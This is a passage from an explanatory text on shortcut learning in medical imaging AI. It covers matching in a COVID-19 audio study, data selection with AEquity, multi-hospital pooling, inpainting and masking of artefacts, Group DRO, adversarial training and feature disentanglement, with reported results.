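The missing images may already exist in the hospital's archive. The X-ray on which a doctor first diagnosed a pneumothorax usually predates the drain, so a developer can look for it there. If a hospital supplied only images of sick patients, the developer needs images of healthy patients from the same hospital, because images of healthy patients from elsewhere would leave the hospital a perfect predictor of disease.

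### Matching, and the COVID-19 audio study

*Matching* balances several attributes at once. Researchers group people who share the same values for every chosen attribute, keep equal numbers with and without the disease in each group, and exclude the rest. In the remaining data, none of these attributes predicts the label, alone or in combination.

In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) used matching to test whether AI can detect COVID-19 from the sound of a person's voice or cough. They found 93 papers reporting evidence that it can, 44 of which gave performance scores above 0.90. As part of the UK government's pandemic response, the team collected recordings from 67,842 people, 23,514 of whom had tested positive. Participants read a sentence aloud, coughed and breathed out sharply.

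The way people joined the study created a shortcut. Some came from a survey of randomly chosen residents of England, and others from the national testing service, where most people took a test because they felt ill. Among participants, 96% of those infected had symptoms, compared with 27% of those not infected. In the researchers' illustration of the general population, the figures were 65% and 20%. A model could do well in this sample by detecting that someone sounded ill. Predicting infection only from whether a participant had any symptoms would have given an AUROC of 0.85.

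The best audio model had an AUROC of 0.846 when Coppock and colleagues divided participants at random into training and test sets. To find out how much of that came from symptoms, they built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, matched on recruitment source, ten-year age band, gender and six yes-or-no health items, including cough, sore throat and asthma. The AUROC on this matched set was 0.619.

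The two scores come from models trained on different data, so the drop between them is not purely the effect of matching. The model that scored 0.619 on matched people scored 0.800 on an unmatched test set. That drop of about 0.18 is still most of the model's advantage over guessing.

A fall like this may mean that the model failed to learn a real sign of the disease because symptoms were easier to use, or that there was little else to find. Retraining on matched data helps to distinguish these explanations, because symptoms no longer help the model during training. When Coppock and colleagues did this, AUROC on the matched test set rose only from 0.619 to 0.635, and on a matched set from later months it fell from 0.621 to 0.604. This suggests that the recordings held little information about COVID-19 beyond the symptoms. The evidence isn't conclusive, since matching had cut the training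 set from 25,897 people to 5,198, and a model might need more data to learn a faint signal.

Even the remaining signal may not come from the disease. In an exploratory test, the researchers replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person. A simpler classifier's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.55, still above the chance level of 0.50. They attribute the remainder to differences they had not measured, which could include the sound of the room.

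Matching on symptoms is a demanding test, because a cough can be a real effect of COVID-19. The score of 0.619 measures what audio adds to the symptoms people can report for themselves, not the accuracy of audio in a screening programme. To assess screening, the team assembled test sets that resembled the general population and compared the audio model with one that used a symptom checklist and basic personal details.

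| Uninfected people with symptoms | Audio | Checklist | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.819 |
| 20% | 0.733 | 0.757 | 0.787 |
| 30% | 0.716 | 0.733 | 0.761 |

The checklist did better than audio every time. Adding audio to it raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03. That gain was statistically significant in the middle scenario but did not reliably make the test more useful. When Coppock and colleagues weighed infections prevented against the harm of unnecessary isolation, the checklist alone was sometimes the better choice. On another research group's data, the checklist scored 0.81 and their audio model 0.68.

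The study recommends that future researchers plan for matching before recruiting participants. Matching afterwards excludes everyone without a counterpart, which here was most of the participants.

### Choosing which patients to add

A developer who can collect more data has to decide which patients to collect it from. AEquity, a tool from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, estimates which group's data are hardest to learn from. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*) designed it to reduce differences in accuracy between patient groups rather than to remove shortcuts, although accuracy differences and shortcuts often occur together.

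AEquity uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it. The developer takes a small sample of patients from one group who share a diagnosis, such as Black patients with pneumonia, and trains the autoencoder on the features that an existing encoder produces for their images. Repeating this with larger samples gives a curve of reconstruction error against sample size. AEquity calculates a score from the curvature, and a higher score means the group needs more examples.

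The developer then calculates the same score for all groups combined. If the combined score is lower than the score for each group, the rule is to collect equal numbers from every group. If it is higher than the score for any one group, it is to prioritise the group with the highest score.

Gulamali and colleagues tested this on public chest X-rays. They calculated the scores from 1,024 images, half from Black patients and half from White patients, and then selected up to 30,000 images according to the rule. With a standard image network, the accuracy gap between the two groups shrank for all nine findings, by between 29% and 96.5%. Four of the nine show how differently that can happen:

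| Finding | AUROC, White patients | AUROC, Black patients | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.64 → 0.69 | 90.6% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.68 → 0.70 | 49.4% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 96.5% |
| Consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces) | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 29.0% |

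A developer would hope for the atelectasis result, because the model improved a lot for Black patients and got no worse for White patients. The largest percentage change, for cardiomegaly, was only about 0.01 in absolute terms. For consolidation, the gap shrank, but the model got worse for everyone.

The results were weaker with a vision transformer, a larger and more accurate type of network. AEquity indicated no change to the natural mix of patients for four of the nine findings. AUROC for pneumonia rose from 0.771 to 0.784 in Black patients with no loss for White patients, but AUROC for atelectasis and pneumothorax fell slightly in both groups.

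The rule also needs checking. When the team used a US health survey to predict death within five years, the reported scores were 7.0 for White patients and 6.6 for Black patients. The published rule would have prioritised White patients, but the researchers prioritised Black patients and reported that the gap shrank by up to 80%.

AEquity can also help choose a label. Among patients in insurance records whom a model flagged as likely to have high costs, Black and White patients had clearly different scores, a sign that "high cost" did not describe equally sick people in the two groups. The difference disappeared when the label was the number of active chronic conditions. More data would not have fixed the problem with the cost label. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, says in Mount Sinai's *New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data* that such tools are "only part of the solution"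 and that data collection has to change too.

### When a second hospital makes the model worse

New data can also create a shortcut. If a developer added mostly sick patients from one group, group membership would start to predict the disease. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the same thing happens with hospitals. They trained models on chest X-rays from one of four public collections, then added a second collection and trained again. Testing nine labels on every ordered pair of collections gave 108 comparisons.

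They measured *worst-group accuracy*, which is the lowest accuracy among the four groups in each test set (sick and healthy patients from each of the two hospitals). Adding images from the second hospital to the training data lowered it in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), even though half of the test groups came from that hospital. When the researchers kept the total number of training images constant, it fell in 51% of comparisons, so some of the benefit of a second hospital comes from having more images.

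The likely cause is the hospital shortcut that Zech and colleagues found, because disease rates differed between the collections. Pneumonia, for example, appeared in 6.8% of images in one and 1.3% in another. In 37 of the 47 comparisons that got worse, accuracy rose for aligned cases and fell for misaligned ones, as expected if the models relied on the hospital.

As in Zech and colleagues' study, the hospital was easy to detect. Encoders trained only to detect disease produced features that identified the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals that had supplied none of their training data. A patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the centre of the image was enough to tell one pair of collections from the other 99.6% of the time.

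Adding data from a second hospital almost always improved results for cardiomegaly but often worsened them for pneumonia, which is harder to see. For most diseases, results were worse when the added hospital had a lower rate of disease than the original one.

Compton and colleagues then balanced the data by discarding healthy images from the hospital with less disease until both hospitals had the same disease rate. Balancing improved 45 of the 47 comparisons in which adding the second hospital's data had done harm, but only 33 ended up better than training on one hospital alone. Among the 61 comparisons in which adding the data had helped, balancing made 26 worse, probably because it discarded so much data. For instance, to match pneumonia rates of 6.8% and 1.3%, a developer would have to cut the collection with the lower rate from 113,000 images to about 22,000. Balancing helped most when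 the disease rates were far apart.

Part of the improvement may be unrelated to shortcuts. Discarding healthy images makes the disease more common in the training data, so the model predicts it more often and misses fewer sick patients at both hospitals. That alone would raise worst-group accuracy when the worst group consists of sick patients. Reweighting with the formula above would avoid this effect because it keeps the overall rate of disease the same, but the study did not test it.

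Balancing can also fail because knowing the hospital may still help a model interpret an X-ray, even when disease is equally common at both hospitals. Compton and colleagues take this explanation from earlier theoretical work. Suppose a hazy area can come from either disease or one hospital's scanner. Haze is then stronger evidence of disease at the other hospital, so a model that picks up only partial clues to the hospital can make more mistakes at one than the other. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, the label whose models encoded the least information about the hospital. This fits the explanation but is only one case.

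Additional data may duplicate images a developer already has. In *Dataset Collections*, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026) examined 565,000 three-dimensional medical images from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,000 pairs of duplicates, involving 65,000 images. Some datasets include other datasets under a different name. A developer who pools them may accidentally give a patient extra weight by counting that patient twice, or may test a model on images it was trained on. Developers should therefore check for duplicates before any rebalancing.

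### Preventing the shortcut by design

Some shortcuts are easier to prevent than to correct. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025) is a plan for building and testing a system that grades prostate cancer from biopsy slides. It covers most of the problems described so far, but because it is a plan, it contains no evidence that the precautions work.

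The training slides come from several laboratories and scanners, and each source has its own mix of mild and aggressive cancers. The team plans to sample slides during training so that neither laboratory nor scanner is correlated with grade.

They also scanned some of the same slides on several machines, including 287 slides on five different scanners, which is an inexpensive way to collect missing combinations. The tissue and diagnosis stay the same while the scanner changes, so the scanner cannot predict the grade within that set. The team will use most of the repeat scans for training but exclude one scanner model entirely. They will also use the repeat scans to measure directly how often the system changes its answer when only the scanner is different.

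The protocol assigns every patient to training, tuning or validation before development starts, and all slides from one patient stay together. Slides without a patient identifier go into the training data so that they can't end up in a test set. The researchers will finalize the model's design before using any validation data. Eleven of the validation cohorts are fully external, with different patients, laboratories and scanners from those in the training set.

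One experienced pathologist re-graded a sample of slides from many of the cohorts to separate the model's failures from differences in local grading standards. The authors acknowledge that most of the patients are White, a limitation that neither the re-grading nor the other precautions address.

Pathologists often mark cancerous areas on the glass in pen, so ink can reveal the diagnosis. Balancing would require many benign slides with ink and many cancerous ones without it. The team chose to remove the ink instead. Software blanks out everything around the tissue, including any marks beside it. Where ink lay on the tissue or had blurred the scan, the researchers washed and rescanned the slides they had access to, and excluded those they could not clean.

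## Erasing the feature from the image

Washing the ink off a slide removes a shortcut without changing which patients are in the dataset. Developers can do something similar in software by editing the shortcut out of every image. This can work even when all the images with the feature have the same diagnosis, a case rebalancing cannot handle. But the edit may also delete signs of the disease or leave a trace that becomes a new shortcut.

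| Method | Steps | Annotation needed | Trace it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Cut the image down to a rectangle around the organ, then resize it | A box around the organ | How much the organ was enlarged |
| Masking | Outline the organ and blank out everything else, or outline the shortcut and blank that out | An outline in every image | The size and shape of the outline |
| Inpainting | Outline the shortcut and let a generative model fill the gap with plausible tissue | The location of the shortcut in every image | The texture of the generated pixels |
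| Standardising | Adjust brightness, contrast and sharpness to a common level | None for individual images | Any difference that the adjustment misses, such as noise |

When a dataset has thousands of images, developers usually outline the organ by hand in only some of them, then train a *segmentation* network on those outlines and use it to outline the organ in the rest.

A mask can itself reveal the diagnosis, even when it hides everything else. In Sourget and colleagues' masked retinal images, enlarging the visible area in one group was enough for perfect classification. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, covered each skin lesion with a black box and replaced the skin around it with the average of all the training images. Little remained except the size and position of the box, yet networks still distinguished malignant from benign lesions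 with an AUROC of 0.67. When the box covered at least 70% of the image, AUROC fell to 0.60. Lesion size can be a real sign of melanoma, but size in the picture is unreliable because photographers work at different distances. Using masks of one fixed size, or varying their size at random in both classes, would reduce this leakage.

### Painting over a coloured patch

Some skin images in the ISIC Archive show an elliptical coloured patch for calibrating colour. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) found patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of 2,506 malignant ones.

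The researchers first trained a standard network on the unedited images. To remove the patches, they reused masks from an earlier project, which had located the patches by how far their colours differed from skin. Some masks missed the edge of a patch, and the inpainting model, which fills in the masked area, might have used the leftover pixels to restore the patch, so the researchers enlarged every mask slightly. The model had first been trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, so they trained it further on skin images without patches. They then used it to paint over every patch in the training set and trained a second network on the edited images.

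To measure how much each network relied on patches, Nauta and colleagues removed them from benign test images and pasted them into malignant ones. They used only the 361 malignant images in which the pasted patch did not cover the lesion.

| Test images | Original network correct | Retrained network correct |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, patch visible | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign, patch painted over | 78.8% | 99.3% |
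| Malignant, no patch | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 19.1% | 51.2% |

A patch beside a malignant lesion made the original network miss about four in five cancers. The retrained network did much better but still missed almost half. Painting skin over the same spot did not cause a similar drop, so the patch's position does not explain the errors. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the retrained network gave unreliable answers because it had never seen a patch. A clinic that uses such a network should therefore remove patches from new images too. Alternatively, the developer could paste patches into both benign and malignant training images.

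The painted skin may have become a weak shortcut, since it appeared only in benign images in the edited training set. When the researchers painted over random spots in images that had never contained a patch, the share of cancers detected fell from 90.2% to 87.0% for the original network and from 86.8% to 79.3% for the retrained one. They saw little evidence of a new shortcut, and some of the drop occurred because the paint covered part of a lesion. But the paint covered lesions for both networks, and the retrained network's detection rate fell more than twice as far. If the problem did arise, they suggest adding randomly painted images to the training data.

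Retraining did not clearly improve the network's diagnoses. On test images without patches, it correctly classified more benign lesions (58.6%, up from 53.7%) but fewer malignant ones (86.8%, down from 90.2%). All the test images came from the same archive, so the study can't show whether the correction would help at another clinic.

### Erasing the whole background

Bissoto and colleagues took on a harder problem, with seven artefacts instead of one: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. They labelled these by hand in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. No single artefact correlated strongly with malignancy, but all seven were easy to detect. Networks could still identify each with an AUROC of at least 0.71 after the researchers hid 90% of the image.

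To erase the artefacts, they kept the lesion and replaced everything around it with the average training image. They also tried a training method that discourages the encoder from holding information about the artefacts. For a severe test, they selected training images in which the artefacts were strongly linked to malignancy, and paired them with an inverted test set. The Atlas served as an external test set, with both dermoscopic images (taken through a skin microscope) and ordinary clinical photographs. These are the AUROCs for the one network design on which they tried every approach:

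| Approach | Inverted test set | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Background erased | 0.624 | 0.705 | not reported |
| Trained to ignore the artefacts | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

Erasing the background helped most on the inverted set but slightly lowered performance on the external one. With a larger network, the gain on the inverted set was only 0.03 and the loss on the Atlas was 0.06. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that current methods were not ready to solve the problem.

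Among networks trained on ordinary ISIC images, where the artefacts were not exaggerated, erasing the background lowered AUROC from 0.863 to 0.815 on other ISIC images and from 0.835 to 0.771 on the Atlas. Removing shortcuts peculiar to ISIC should not have hurt performance on the Atlas, so either the surrounding skin contains real diagnostic information or the two collections share some of the same shortcuts. Errors in the Atlas outlines, which came from a segmentation network, may also have contributed to the drop there.

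The two studies' results differ partly because the artefacts differ. A calibration patch usually lies beside the lesion and has a distinctive colour, so Nauta and colleagues could remove it without changing the rest of the image. Hair, bubbles and rulers often cross the lesion, so blanking out the background leaves the parts over the lesion in place. It also deletes healthy skin that a dermatologist might want to see. The patch was also a much stronger clue to the diagnosis, since it never appeared beside a cancer.

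But the studies also measured success differently. Nauta and colleagues tested whether their network still responded to patches, and found that it responded much less, while Bissoto and colleagues tested whether diagnosis improved on outside data. Removing a shortcut can reduce a network's response to it without improving diagnosis on outside data, and Nauta and colleagues' results on patch-free images suggest that this might have happened with their network.

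### Keeping only the lungs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers pooled X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from different public sources. *Classification of COVID-19 on chest X-Ray images using Deep Learning model* (2021) gives two reasons for segmenting the lungs in such data. About 30% of the COVID-19 images showed leads from heart monitors, and one source of comparison images contained children, while the COVID-19 patients were mostly adults. Segmentation removes leads outside the lungs, but a child's lungs still look different from an adult's.

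*Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) measured how much of the difference between sources remains, using 2,678 X-rays from eight sources. One repository supplied 418 of the 503 COVID-19 images, and a dataset from a pneumonia-detection competition supplied nearly all the normal ones. The team trained a segmentation network, checked its outlines by eye, redrew the bad ones by hand and retrained it, repeating this until they were satisfied.

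The best F1 score for COVID-19, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.94 with whole images and 0.83 with only the lungs visible. The drop could mean that segmentation had removed a shortcut or useful information, so Teixeira and colleagues trained networks to identify where an image came from. Segmentation lowered the best F1 score on this task from 0.93 to 0.78, so it had hidden part of the difference between sources. But networks could still recognise images from the pneumonia competition, which supplied most of the normal images, with an F1 score of up to 0.91.

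The same study trained networks on COVID-19 images from one group of sources and tested them on images from another. The best AUROC was 0.90. The study ran this test only on segmented images, so the result does not show that segmentation narrowed the gap between internal and external performance. Most of the uninfected patients in both groups came from the pneumonia competition, which made the test easier because a network could still do well by recognising that dataset.

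In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten published network designs on 20,515 X-rays from a UK national database. For comparison, they then retrained the best three on images cropped to a rectangle around the lungs, which still included the heart and the centre of the chest. A segmentation network trained on a separate dataset outlined the lungs, and software removed stray regions or flagged doubtful outlines for a person to inspect. These checks matter because if the segmentation network outlines diseased lungs badly, the classifier can use those errors as a shortcut.

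Cropping did not improve performance overall. On 11,204 X-rays from hospitals in Leeds, which had supplied no training data, the best design scored an AUROC of 0.78 with whole images and 0.77 with cropped ones. The whole-image version had scored 0.75 on held-out images from the national database, so its performance did not drop in Leeds. On 852 X-rays from a hospital in Granada, Spain, the whole-image version scored 0.71, and cropping slightly improved two of the three designs. That improvement may have nothing to do with shortcuts. The Spanish images were already cropped when Harkness and colleagues received them, so cropping the training images made the two sets look more alike.

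The crops still contained tubes, wires and bones that indicate how ill or frail a patient is, as well as clues to the direction of the X-ray beam. Radiographers usually take an image from front to back when a patient is too ill to stand for the standard view. Front-to-back images made up 83% of the positive training images and 65% of the negative ones. The outline of the heart changes with the direction of the beam, so removing the edges of the picture does not hide the direction. After cropping, the best design raised more false alarms on front-to-back images.

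*Improving Classification Model Performance on Chest X-Rays through Lung Segmentation* (2022) concluded the opposite, that segmentation helps models generalise, and reported an accuracy of 0.946 at separating abnormal X-rays from normal ones. However, its classification data came from COVIDx, a pooled public collection in which even the lung regions of the images contain shortcuts.

Developers who segment their training images must also segment the images from each new hospital. When Sourget and colleagues trained networks only on lungs and tested them on whole X-rays from the NIH, AUROC for an enlarged heart was 0.58, compared with 0.72 for networks trained on whole images. The lungs-only networks had never seen anything outside the lungs, so this result is poor evidence against segmentation. (The exact outline also removes most of the heart.)

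### Contrast and sharpness

The shortcuts in COVIDx include contrast and sharpness, which depend on how each hospital acquires its images. Zhang, Griner and colleagues built detectors for these two properties in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023). They took 46,894 X-rays with no abnormal findings, split them at random, and altered the contrast or sharpness of one half. They then trained networks to tell the halves apart. Neither half contained disease, so the networks could learn only the altered property.

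Before using the detectors, Zhang and colleagues tested them on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health in the US, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals over the same months. The detectors scored between 0.47 and 0.56 at separating the two groups, close to chance. When the researchers artificially made the groups differ in contrast or sharpness, the detectors separated them perfectly.

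On COVIDx, the sharpness detector separated infected from uninfected patients with an AUROC of 0.84, and the contrast detector scored 0.81, although neither had learned anything about COVID-19. A diagnostic model trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on its own test set but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three external ones. A model trained on the Henry Ford data scored 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same external sets. COVIDx mixes sources that differ in many other ways, so contrast and sharpness may explain only part of the drop in its model's performance.

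Zhang and colleagues propose standardising the two properties but did not test a correction. The simplest kind of standardisation subtracts an image's mean brightness μ from each pixel value x and divides by the standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Linear intensity normalisation can correct for a machine that records every value x as 1.2x + 10, but not for one that brightens dark areas more than light ones. Histogram equalisation can handle the second case. It reassigns the grey levels so that each is about equally common, which cancels any change that keeps the pixels in the same order from dark to light. *Classification of COVID-19 on chest X-Ray images using Deep Learning model* combined it with lung segmentation. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) addresses non-linear differences between machines from different manufacturers.

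Disease also changes contrast, which complicates standardisation. A large effusion turns part of the lung white, which shifts the mean and distribution of grey levels, so standardisation alters the rest of that image differently from a healthy one. Black borders and masks also distort the calculation unless the developer excludes the black pixels. None of these adjustments makes sharpness uniform. Blurring every image to match the least sharp would, but it could also erase the faint line that marks a small pneumothorax.

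The contrast detector also separated real X-rays from realistic synthetic ones almost perfectly. An inpainting model could likewise leave a detectable trace that people do not notice, which is another reason to apply it equally to both classes.

### Surgical tools and lighting

Some shortcuts cannot be erased because they belong in the picture. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) examines models that watch video of keyhole gallbladder surgery and mark where it is safe or dangerous to cut. The 2,627 training and test images came from 289 operations at 136 institutions. Experienced surgeons keep their instruments in the safe zone and point the light at it, so a model can locate the zone from the equipment instead of the anatomy. If a less experienced surgeon moved an instrument into a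 dangerous area, the model might mark that area as safe.

The team added more instruments rather than erasing the existing ones. They cut out 215 pictures of tools from the training videos and pasted them into training images at random positions and angles, so that a tool's position was less predictive of the safe zone. To address lighting, they brightened a random spot in each image.

They tested the tool correction on 23 short clips in which the instruments moved but the background barely did. They chose 50 pairs of frames from each clip and scored how well the model's predictions for the two frames overlapped, with 1 meaning the predictions were identical.

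| Training | Average overlap | Worst clip |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.873 | 0.668 |
| One tool pasted in | 0.893 | 0.698 |
| Two tools pasted in | 0.908 | 0.765 |
| Three tools pasted in | 0.897 | 0.780 |
| Two black tool shapes pasted in | 0.879 | 0.652 |

The black shapes hid as much of the image as real tools did but brought almost no benefit, so the improvement came from showing the model realistic tools in unusual places.

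The lighting correction reduced a more dangerous error. With extra light simulated inside the predicted safe zone, the original model relabeled as safe 5% of the pixels it had marked as dangerous, compared with 1.5% for the corrected model. This was an easy test because the simulated light was the same kind used in training. The tool test used real movement, so it is stronger evidence.

Because a model can be consistent and still wrong, Protserov and colleagues also compared its output with expert annotations, and agreement was about the same before and after correction. But those annotations come from operations with the usual tool positions and lighting. The team has not tested the model on operations by less experienced surgeons, where they expect the correction to matter most.

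Random changes to the training images can also counter a shortcut based only on position. Protserov and colleagues describe an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, in which models that outline skin lesions did worse when the lesion was off-centre. Randomly cropping the training images helped. For fetal ultrasound, where text and measuring marks revealed the outline of the organ, Lin and colleagues removed the marks by inpainting.

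### Choosing what to erase

Erasure suits visible marks that are easy to outline and do not overlap the disease. Examples include calibration patches, text, measuring marks, the metal tokens in the corners of X-rays, and rulers that lie beside the lesion. The developer should apply the same edit to images from both classes and to every new image, and check that a network cannot predict the diagnosis from the edited area alone.

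A chest drain is a poor candidate for erasure, even though it is visible and local. It often crosses the lung, so an inpainting model would have to generate tissue where a radiologist looks for a pneumothorax. Painting out drains also would not add the untreated pneumothorax cases that the dataset lacks.

Erasure is least suitable for attributes that affect the whole image, such as the hospital, scanner, beam direction or patient's age. Cropping leaves most of the evidence in place, and standardisation removes only the differences someone thought to adjust for. If the attribute is recorded, rebalancing the data or changing the training method is a better choice.

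## Training a model to ignore a known shortcut

When a shortcut is hard to edit out of the images, a developer can change the training objective instead. Several families of methods aim for low average error plus a second goal, such as performing well in every group of patients or learning features that do not reveal the shortcut.

### Protecting the worst-performing group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) sorts the training data into groups by label and attribute, then minimises the error in the group where it is highest. The 400 X-rays in the earlier example form four groups, one for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. Suppose one model is wrong on 5% of the 300 aligned images and 60% of the 100 misaligned ones, while another is wrong on 20% of the images in every group. Standard training favours the first model, which has the lower average error (18.75%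 against 20%). Group DRO favours the second, because its worst group has an error of 20% instead of 60%.

In symbols, the objective is

min_θ max_g E_g[ℓ(θ)]

where θ stands for the network's weights, ℓ is the loss (a measure of error on one image) and E_g is the average over group g. The training procedure gives each group a weight and raises it while that group's loss is high. In rebalancing, by contrast, the weights depend only on the size of each group and stay fixed.

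Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that Group DRO is not enough on its own for large networks. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where very few of the blond people were men. Accuracy on test images in the worst group was 41.1% with both standard training and Group DRO. The networks had memorised the training images in every group, so Group DRO had almost no training errors to correct.

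A strong penalty on large network weights prevented the memorisation. Worst-group accuracy then rose to 86.7% with Group DRO but fell to 37.8% with standard training. Stopping training early worked about as well, giving 88.3% with Group DRO and 25.0% with standard training. Average accuracy fell by one to three percentage points. Because accuracy tends to drop most between training and test in small groups, Sagawa and colleagues also suggest adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, where C is a constant that the developer tunes.

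Group DRO has had mixed results on medical images. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it raised worst-group accuracy on CheXpert from 31.2% to 74.5%, while average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 78.9%. It failed in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025), where the shortcut was a small square added to CheXpert images. When the square was 95% aligned with pneumothorax, the gap in sensitivity between aligned and misaligned cases was 0.98 with Group DRO and 0.91 with standard training. But Boland and colleagues did not tune Group DRO to their data and had fewer than 3,000 training images, very few of them misaligned.

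### Adversarial training

Adversarial training removes the attribute from the features themselves. The network has two final layers, as in the test that Brown and colleagues designed. One predicts the disease and the other, called the adversary, predicts the attribute. The objective for the encoder is

L = L_disease − λ L_attribute

where each term is the loss of one final layer and λ sets the strength of the correction. Because of the minus sign, the encoder's objective improves when the attribute becomes harder to predict. The adversary, meanwhile, keeps training to predict the attribute from whatever remains. If even a well-trained adversary does no better than guessing, the features no longer reveal the attribute, at least to a predictor of that kind.

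Many implementations use a *gradient reversal layer*, which comes from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). Networks learn from corrections, called gradients, that travel backwards from the final layers to the encoder. The reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients coming back by −λ, so each step that improves the adversary also changes the encoder in a way that makes the adversary's task harder.

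Adversarial training can interfere with diagnosis when the attribute and the disease are strongly linked. If the attribute matches the diagnosis in 95% of the training images, the diagnosis alone is enough to guess the attribute correctly 95% of the time. Features that reveal the disease perfectly therefore also reveal the attribute, even if they contain no other trace of it. Forcing the adversary down to chance would degrade the disease information in those features. The audit surrogates that appeared to detect invisible drains had the same problem, and the remedies are similar. The developer can rebalance the data first or train a separate adversary for each diagnosis.

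The conflict is milder when the shortcut is only weakly linked to the disease. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) tried to make a pneumonia model ignore the direction of the X-ray beam. In their training data from CheXpert, 3.9% of back-to-front images and 2.1% of front-to-back images showed pneumonia, the reverse of the usual pattern. Their adversary predicted the beam direction from the pneumonia score alone. They alternated between training the adversary on the whole dataset and adjusting the pneumonia model on a single small batch.

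Janizek and colleagues then tested the model on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system whose labels came from the same software. The adversarial model did better there than a standard model and models corrected by reweighting, matching or supplying the beam direction as an input. Matching required deleting 77,117 images, 35% of the training data, whereas adversarial training used every image.

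### Splitting the features

*Feature disentanglement* gives the attribute its own part of the encoder's output. The encoder produces two sets of numbers, z₁ and z₂. One final layer predicts the disease from z₁, and another predicts the attribute from z₂. The objective is

L = L_cls + λ D(z₁, z₂)

where L_cls is the average loss of the two predictions and D measures how strongly z₁ and z₂ depend on each other. Ideally, z₁ ends up with the signs of disease and no trace of the attribute, and only z₁ contributes to the diagnosis.

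One measure of the dependence is *distance correlation*, which compares how far apart every two patients in a batch are in z₁ with how far apart they are in z₂. It is zero only if z₁ and z₂ are independent. Another is mutual information, the measure behind the audit scores. It is hard to calculate directly for sets of numbers, so a method called MINE estimates it by training an extra network to tell real pairs of z₁ and z₂ from pairs that combine two different patients.

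*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ. Applying it to z₁ and z₂ is questionable, because two sets of numbers can have the same distribution and still be completely dependent. If z₂ were an exact copy of z₁, the discrepancy would be about zero.

These methods usually deal with one shortcut at a time. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) minimise mutual information for several shortcuts at once. They report less reliance on all of them in MRI scans and X-rays from three large datasets.

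### Comparing the methods on the same data

The most complete comparison is the benchmark by Müller and Berens, which includes the experiment on pleural effusion and patient sex. They tested adversarial training, three kinds of feature splitting and rebalancing by oversampling, separately and in combination. A second task was to detect drusen (deposits beneath the retina) in retinal scans, where the shortcut was an artificial filter that weakened a narrow band of detail in the image. A third task used handwritten digits, with stroke thickness as the shortcut. In all three training sets, the shortcut matched the label in 95% of the images.

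Predicting the attribute from z₁ (or from all the features, for adversarial training) measured how much shortcut information remained. Each prediction used the 30 most similar images. An accuracy of 50% means no usable information was left.

| Method | Effusion, inverted test (AUROC) | Sex predictable from features | Drusen, inverted test (AUROC) | Filter predictable from features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
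| Standard training | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.72 | 61% | 0.92 | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
| MINE | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |
| MINE + rebalancing | 0.84 | 50% | 0.97 | 54% |
| MMD | 0.49 | 82% | 0.82 | 88% |
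| MMD + rebalancing | 0.77 | 60% | 0.93 | 96% |

For effusion, rebalancing alone produced nearly all of the improvement. The best alternatives scored only 0.01 higher, which is much less than the variation between training runs. Adding an adversary to the rebalanced data lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.72. Distance correlation had almost no effect by itself but worked well with rebalancing. The link between sex and effusion in the training data may have interfered with it, but that cannot fully explain the result, because MINE scored 0.85 without rebalancing.

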